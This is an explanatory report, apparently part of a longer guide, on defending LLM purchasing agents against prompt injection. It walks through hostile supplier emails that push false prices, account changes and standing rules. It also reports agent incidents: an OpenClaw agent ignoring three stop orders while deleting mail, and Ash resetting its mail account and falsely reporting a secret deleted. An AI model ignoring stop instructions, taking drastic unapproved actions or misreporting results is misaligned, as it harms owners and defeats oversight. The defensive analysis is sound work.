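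Multi-CaMeL assumes that one agent gives tasks to others below it. This doesn't describe the purchasing agent's dealings with a supplier's sales agent, which works for another company and may send its own requests at any time.

Untrusted data can influence even a program that runs correctly. If the program orders from the cheaper supplier, the suppliers' emails determine which one it chooses. Critics cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues say CaMeL's interpreter can also miss an influence. For example, a program might set "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" if a supplier's email mentions a strike. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays at "no" because of the email, but the interpreter may still label it as trusted.

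Tracking influence is harder still when a model reads the untrusted text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which reconstructs how outside text affected an agent's tool calls, even if the model paraphrased the text or only used it to choose an action. It works after the event, so it can help an investigator but can't block an order in time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive parts of a tool call.

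CaMeL also depends on a model that can write good programs. *CapLite* (2026) presents a defence for agents on small models that doesn't require the model to write its own security rules. It also compares this defence with ones that only add text to the model's input. One of these repeats the user's request, but 969 of 7,432 attacks still succeeded against it in tests on eight models.

### What a person has to see before approving

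If a rule blocks an action that the company might want, the harness can hold the action and ask a person to approve it. This only helps if the person can see what they are approving. For example, to detect a fraudulent change to a supplier's account number, a finance clerk needs to see the old and new numbers, who asked for the change and when the next payment is due. A message such as "Update supplier record?" would not be enough. Ordinary software should take these details from the tool call and the stored records, because a hostile email might have influenced any explanation the model writes.

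Zhou and Zhang add that an approval screen should explain what extra access the person would be granting and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. The system should also record exactly what the person approved. They describe a method called SUDP, in which a separate program holds the passwords. That program carries out only the operation that matches the approval, so the agent can't get approval for one account number and then enter another.

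People may stop reading approval requests if they get too many. CaMeL's developers and Costa and colleagues both warn of this fatigue, but neither group measured it. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. His case shows that an expert can make such a mistake, but not how often people approve harmful actions or after how many requests their attention declines. A company would have to measure this itself, for example by occasionally sending a test request with a false account number.

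The company can reduce the number of approval requests without giving the agent more freedom. Zhou and Zhang suggest asking once for approval of several related steps and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. If a buyer has approved an order for twenty sets of bearings at a given price, the agent doesn't need to ask again before it reserves stock and sends the order form. It should ask again if the price or the supplier changes.

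### The purchasing agent under these rules

The pump manufacturer can now decide which actions each channel may trigger. In the table, "approval" means that the agent may prepare the action, but a person with the necessary authority must release it.

| Channel | Reply about an order | Place an order | Change a bank account or delivery address | Send out an internal document | Save a standing rule |
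|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file and schedule | Allowed | Allowed | Never | Never | Allowed |
| Staff chat | Allowed | Allowed | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Supplier mail | Allowed | Approval | Never | Never | Never |
| Shared price sheet | Never | Approval | Never | Never | Never |
| Suppliers' agents | Allowed | Approval | Never | Never | Never |

"Allowed" actions still have limits, so a buyer can't use the staff chat to order more than their budget permits. The memory file and the supplier records have no row of their own because each entry keeps the label of the channel it came from. Saving a sentence from a supplier's email therefore doesn't give it more authority.

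If several channels influenced the choice of an action, the strictest of their rules applies. The company makes an exception for prices and delivery dates. Once a buyer has chosen what to order and from whom, a supplier's email may fill in these details, and the order still counts as the buyer's choice. Without this exception, every order based on a quote would need approval.

Suppose a dishonest salesperson at the bearing supplier emails the agent to say that a set of bearings now costs €183 instead of €175, although the supplier hasn't raised its prices. He also gives a new bank account, asks for deliveries to go to a depot, requests a copy of a competitor's quote and tells the agent always to prefer his company.

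The email passes the mail server's checks because the supplier sent it from his own account. The harness stores the text in a variable, records the supplier as its writer, and has a quarantined model extract the price and the requests. Even if the email completely deceives this model, the model has no tools to act on it.

If the agent tries to change the bank account or the delivery address, the order system rejects the edit. The harness passes the original email to finance, where a clerk calls the supplier on the number already on record. If the change were genuine, the clerk would request it in the staff chat and a second person would approve it. The mail tool blocks the agent from sending the competitor's quote because the bearing supplier isn't permitted to read it, and the memory tool blocks it from saving the instruction to prefer his company.

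The false price gets through without any check failing, because the company allows supplier emails to provide prices for orders. A buyer had asked that morning for twenty sets from this supplier, so the agent orders them for €3,660 instead of €3,500.

The company can limit the damage by requiring approval for any price more than 5 per cent above a reference price. If the reference is the last price the agent paid, a salesperson could raise the price by 5 per cent ten times without triggering an approval, and the bearings would then cost about 63 per cent more (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Using a price in a signed contract as the reference prevents this. A yearly budget would also limit the total loss from many small overcharges.

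### The tasks that become harder

The restrictions also affect honest suppliers. If one writes that its warehouse has moved and returns should go to a new address, the agent can't update the record. A person has to make the change, even though it may be harmless and urgent.

Unexpected answers cause more trouble. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when agents running CaMeL failed at ordinary tasks, it was usually because the model had committed to a program before seeing the data. If a supplier replies that a bearing is no longer available and suggests a replacement, an ordinary agent could check the measurements and ask for a new quote. A CaMeL agent can do this only if the privileged model included that case in the program. Otherwise it has to go back to the buyer.

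A program may also continue when it should stop, even if no outsider interferes. In several of their tests, an agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one instead, which the program used without detecting the difference. The purchasing agent could likewise compare one supplier's price for the right bearing with another supplier's price for a slightly smaller one.

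These restrictions hamper negotiation most, because each reply depends on what the other side has just written. The company could let the quarantined model extract only a price, a quantity and a delivery date, and let the agent accept, refuse or make a counteroffer within fixed limits. This would work for standard parts, but if a supplier offered to redesign a valve in return for a longer contract, none of the fields could hold that offer and a human buyer would have to read the email.

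## Stopping the agent, undoing its actions and answering for them

The false price for bearings got through because the pump manufacturer had decided to let the agent take prices from suppliers' emails. Some harmful actions will get past the checks under any set of rules. The company then has to stop the agent, repair what it can and work out who is responsible.

### Why a stop message may not stop anything

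A buyer who sees the purchasing agent doing something wrong will probably type "stop" in the staff chat. The harness normally adds this to the context window like any other message, so the model may still produce another tool call. If the harness holds new messages until the current task is finished, the message will reach the model too late to stop that task.

A model that follows a stop command can still leave scheduled jobs running. It may also follow a stop command from the wrong person, as when an impostor took over Ash, one of the agents in the OpenClaw study, and got it to start shutting itself down. The company can avoid both problems by building the stop command into the harness, which would check the sender's account ID, end the task and suspend the schedule without involving the model.

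### The inbox that an agent kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described on the social network X how her OpenClaw agent had ignored her instructions. According to Goldman (2026), Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the agent running commands to clear out old mail. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on.

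Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes there. The agent admitted breaking her instruction and promised not to do so again, but the promise would carry over to later conversations only if the harness saved it.

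Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the context window. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction to wait was lost as a result. This would explain why the agent had behaved well with the smaller test inbox. But it is her own diagnosis, and she was unsure about part of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but didn't know whether she had missed one.

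Compaction could explain why the agent began deleting mail, but it doesn't easily explain why three new messages failed to stop it. The harness may have held them back from the model, or the model may have read them and kept deleting. The screenshot doesn't show which happened, and the two problems need different fixes.

Either way, the approval rule was only text for the model to read. In its advice on OpenClaw, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because the agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. If Yue's mail tool had refused to delete anything without her approval, losing the instruction would have done little harm.

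### What continues after each kind of stop

The company can also stop its agent by ending its processes, revoking its credentials or blocking its outgoing traffic. None of these measures can recall a message that has reached its recipient or a document that someone has copied.

| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop message in the chat | Whatever the model stops in response | The current task, scheduled jobs, background programs |
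| Ending the agent's processes | The agent's loop on that machine | Jobs that another program starts later, tasks already passed to other agents |
| Revoking its credentials | New access to mail, orders and records | Work on local files, forwarding rules already set up in the mailbox |
| Blocking outgoing traffic | New messages and data transfers from that machine | Local programs, anything running on another company's servers |

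Ending only the agent's main process can leave other programs running. Ash once started two background programs with no end condition, and these could have kept running after the conversation ended. Killing every process on the machine, as Yue did, stops such programs too. But a restarted agent loads the same memory file and schedule, so the company has to remove any hostile notes from the file and unwanted jobs from the schedule before restarting it.

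Revoking credentials also works against a copy of the agent on another machine, if the order system checks the credentials for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that relied on earlier permission decisions, so it could use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. The agent also needs its own credentials. If it shares a buyer's login, revoking that login locks the buyer out too, so staff may hesitate to do it.

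If the agent uses a model on a provider's servers, blocking all outgoing traffic also cuts it off from the model. The agent then can't plan any further, but a program it has already started may continue deleting local files. A block on the company's network wouldn't affect an assistant that runs entirely on the provider's servers, like the one in the ShadowLeak attack.

To stop the purchasing agent, the company should usually block its traffic and revoke its credentials first, since most of the harm would come from emails, orders and changes to records. The company can then save the memory file and the logs before ending the agent's processes. If the agent is destroying local files, the company has to end its processes first, even if this loses evidence.

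Speed matters in any case. If an agent takes r actions a minute, and people need a minutes to notice a problem and b minutes to stop it, the agent takes

r × (a + b)

actions in the meantime. At three orders a minute, with ten minutes to notice and five to stop, that makes 45 orders. A limit of six orders an hour in the order system would reduce this to six, even if people reacted no faster. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks, and ask organisations to test their procedures for containing a compromised agent. A useful test would have a buyer try to stop the agent from a phone while its owner is away.

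### A deletion that left the email in place

Ash was the agent that wrongly claimed to have deleted a confidential message. Shapira and colleagues were testing how it would handle a secret belonging to someone other than its owner. A researcher asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret, and it agreed within limits. Ash later revealed that the secret existed, but not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password.

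Ash had no tool for deleting the email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its entire mail account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still on the website of Proton, the mail provider, and had to set up Ash's mail again by hand.

The command had removed the mail setup from Ash's machine but had no effect on Proton's server. Ash treated the loss of its own access as proof that the email no longer existed. It still wrote in its Moltbook post about the incident that "Nuclear options work".

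An agent usually learns the result of an action from what its tool returns. If a tool reports success after changing the wrong copy, the agent may unknowingly report success too, and asking it to check again with the same tool may not help. The company has to check the system the action was supposed to change, such as the mail server for a deletion or the supplier's order confirmation for a cancellation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

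### Repairing what the agent has done

As Shapira and colleagues point out, Ash could have asked the researcher to change the password, which would have made the email harmless even if nobody deleted it. A company can often limit the harm from a disclosure in this way, by replacing a leaked password or warning the finance department about a false account number, but it has no similar remedy if a list of the prices it is willing to pay leaks.

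A company can restore its own records from a backup, but this also removes legitimate changes made after the backup. If the agent altered one supplier's bank details on Tuesday, restoring Monday's database would erase every other edit from Tuesday. With a detailed log, the company can reverse only the agent's changes. It may also have to restore an earlier version of the agent, including its instructions and memory, or the agent could make the same change again.

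A company can undo an agent's actions more easily if it has prepared for this. Its mail server could move anything the agent deletes to a folder that the agent can't empty, and hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. The company could also agree on cancellation periods with its suppliers.

IMDA describes how the automation company Dayos sorts internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it and how practical human oversight is. Its agent resolves about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the user confirms the solution. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval before acting. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

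Dayos considers every action in the first group reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. But this group includes access requests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a file, Dayos can withdraw the permission but can't undo what that person has read. A company that sorts actions by reversibility has to ask whether it can reverse their consequences as well as the change in the system.

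### A log that connects actions to messages

To find everything a hostile message caused, the company has to connect each action to the messages the agent had read. The harness can give each run of the agent a number, which the other systems include in their own records. For a fraudulent bank account, the combined log might look like this:

| Time on Tuesday | What the entry records | Which system writes it |
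|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Mail 4471 arrives, with its sender's address and the result of the sender check | Mail server |
| 09:20 | Run 88 starts with instruction file version 12, mail 4471 and two memory entries in the context window | Harness |
| 09:20 | The model requests a change to supplier record 210 | Harness |
| 09:21 | The account number in record 210 changes during run 88, with the old and new numbers | Supplier database |

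If the finance department discovers the fraud on Thursday, the company can search for every other run that had mail 4471 in its context window. It can then check what the agent did in those runs and remove any memory entries the agent made.

This shows what the model had read, but not which text made it act. An investigator can measure how much mail 4471 influenced the action by rerunning the agent with and without that mail. The reruns require the full text of the context window and the same version of the model.

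The model's written reasoning can give further clues about why an agent acted as it did. IMDA describes a trial with Google in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance and often included unnecessary personal details. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. But the model also generates this reasoning, which may leave out what influenced an action.

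IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and that logs record on whose behalf it acts. This may not be enough. In the ServiceNow attack, the log would have listed the administrator who started the task, but not the person who wrote the hostile instructions in a ticket. Logs therefore also have to record who wrote the material an agent reads.

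The agent must not be able to alter these records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. They also warn that complete logs become very large and repetitive. IMDA suggests prioritizing risky activities such as payments and database changes. Even so, the company should keep every incoming message for a reasonable period, because an email that looks harmless when it arrives may later turn out to have caused a payment.

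### Tracing an unknown agent to its owner

The company's log is less useful when the agent belongs to someone else. Suppose an unknown agent sends the pump manufacturer thousands of false requests for quotes. The manufacturer can see these messages, and the provider of the agent's model has records of what the agent read, linked to a customer account. But neither can easily match its records to the other's. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to match them.

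An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference number in a reply. The body records the time and asks model providers to search their logs from around that time for the marker. A provider that finds it can identify the account, then warn the customer, suspend the account or release details through a legal process. The agent's operator doesn't need to cooperate, but the provider has to keep the necessary logs and search them honestly.

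In tests where nothing filtered the agent's input, the researchers recovered every reference number they had planted. But a number can disappear when software summarises a text, so they also tried combinations of broader properties, such as a writer's style or the layout of a web page. The provider's software reports a match if it finds enough of these properties. The table shows results with five planted properties.

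| Test material | Properties needed for a match | Marked cases found | Marked cases found after general rewording | Unmarked cases wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 3.6% |

The false matches are a serious problem for a large provider. If 10,000 unmarked conversations were active during the search period, a rate of 1.5 per cent would produce about 150 false matches alongside the one real match. Under a stricter rule that required six of nine properties to match, the method found 79 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2 per cent of the others, which would still produce about 20 false matches. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for people to review. Suspending accounts automatically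 on this basis would punish many innocent customers.

The method fails if the operator runs the model on their own machines or the agent never reads the marked text. An operator who knows the method can also weaken it by rewriting incoming conversations. When the researchers simulated this with someone who knew the possible properties, the share found in the first row of the table fell to 19.2 per cent. The researchers didn't test the method on a real provider's logs. In the tests with web pages and hacking exercises, the marked material was longer than the unmarked, which may have made it easier to detect.

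Even a correct match identifies only the account behind the agent. If a thief has taken control of the purchasing agent through an email, the trace leads to the pump manufacturer, and finding the thief depends on the manufacturer's log.

### Who is liable

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided an early case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. This contradicted the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered Air Canada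 to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The same reasoning could easily apply to an agent that misinforms an honest customer, but it applies less well when the customer has deceived the agent. Moffatt had reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him, whereas the reporter who used forged board minutes to get free goods from Claudius could hardly claim to have done so. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

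Some statutes address parts of the problem. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It leaves other defences open and doesn't determine how the provider and the deploying organisation should share the cost. Most American states have adopted a 1999 model law that lets software agents form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. In those states, the pump manufacturer couldn't escape an order merely because no buyer had seen it.

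The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. For products sold from 9 December 2026, it can make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only individuals, so the pump manufacturer couldn't use it to recover a payment to a thief.

IMDA says organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. This seems fair in the bank fraud, because the company connected supplier mail to an agent that could edit bank details, and it could have required a phone call before any change. The model provider normally wouldn't have known about that combination.

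However, a deploying organisation can't retrain the model, and may not be able to inspect it. If one hostile text works on thousands of companies' agents, the provider is better able to reduce the risk than any of those companies. A software supplier that chooses risky default settings also has some responsibility for what follows, even if its customers could have changed those settings. These points make a good case for sharing liability according to what each party could have prevented.

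A thief who sends a false invoice is clearly responsible, though often impossible to find. Responsibility is harder to assign when someone merely asks for something. After the agent Jarvis disclosed emails containing its owner's social security number, Shapira and colleagues asked, without settling the question, whether the person who requested the emails was responsible or whoever built the agent without sufficient safeguards. The answer should depend partly on what the requester knew. A supplier that innocently asks for "our recent correspondence" and receives a competitor's prices is less to blame than one that worded the request to obtain those prices.

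Companies can settle some of this by contract. IMDA advises them to agree with suppliers on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. But a contract can't take away the rights of people who never signed it. A customer whose data the agent leaks could still bring a claim against the deploying organisation, which would then have to recover the money from its supplier.

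### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance on agents doesn't bind private companies. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures. IMDA last updated the current version, 1.5, on 5 June 2026. CISA (2026), the American agency among the six cyber security agencies, announced their joint advice on 1 May. The advice states that it is general material and not legal advice.

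The American standards institute NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, the initiative prioritises standards for identity, authorisation and security. It develops standards but doesn't itself impose duties on companies. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses firmer language in its standard for agentic AI, but addresses it to government agencies.

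| Guidance | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Clear responsibilities within the organisation and with suppliers, a way to take agents offline, logs that preserve failures, a human contact for users | No |
| Joint advice of the six agencies | A policy on legal accountability and ownership of risk, tested incident response, means to interrupt agents and reverse their actions | No |
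| NIST's initiative | Standards for identity, authorisation and security | No |
| Australian government standard | Kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning | Agencies "must follow" the related laws and policies, but private companies are outside its scope |

The documents also differ on which agents a company should use. The joint advice would limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude one that changes bank details. IMDA lets each organisation decide whether the risk that remains after its precautions is acceptable, and recommends human approval for payments and other irreversible actions. The pump manufacturer's arrangement, in which finance staff check every new account number, fits IMDA's approach better.

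Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. A company can include it in a contract with a supplier, which makes it binding on both. A court could also consider the guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, the question on which Air Canada lost.
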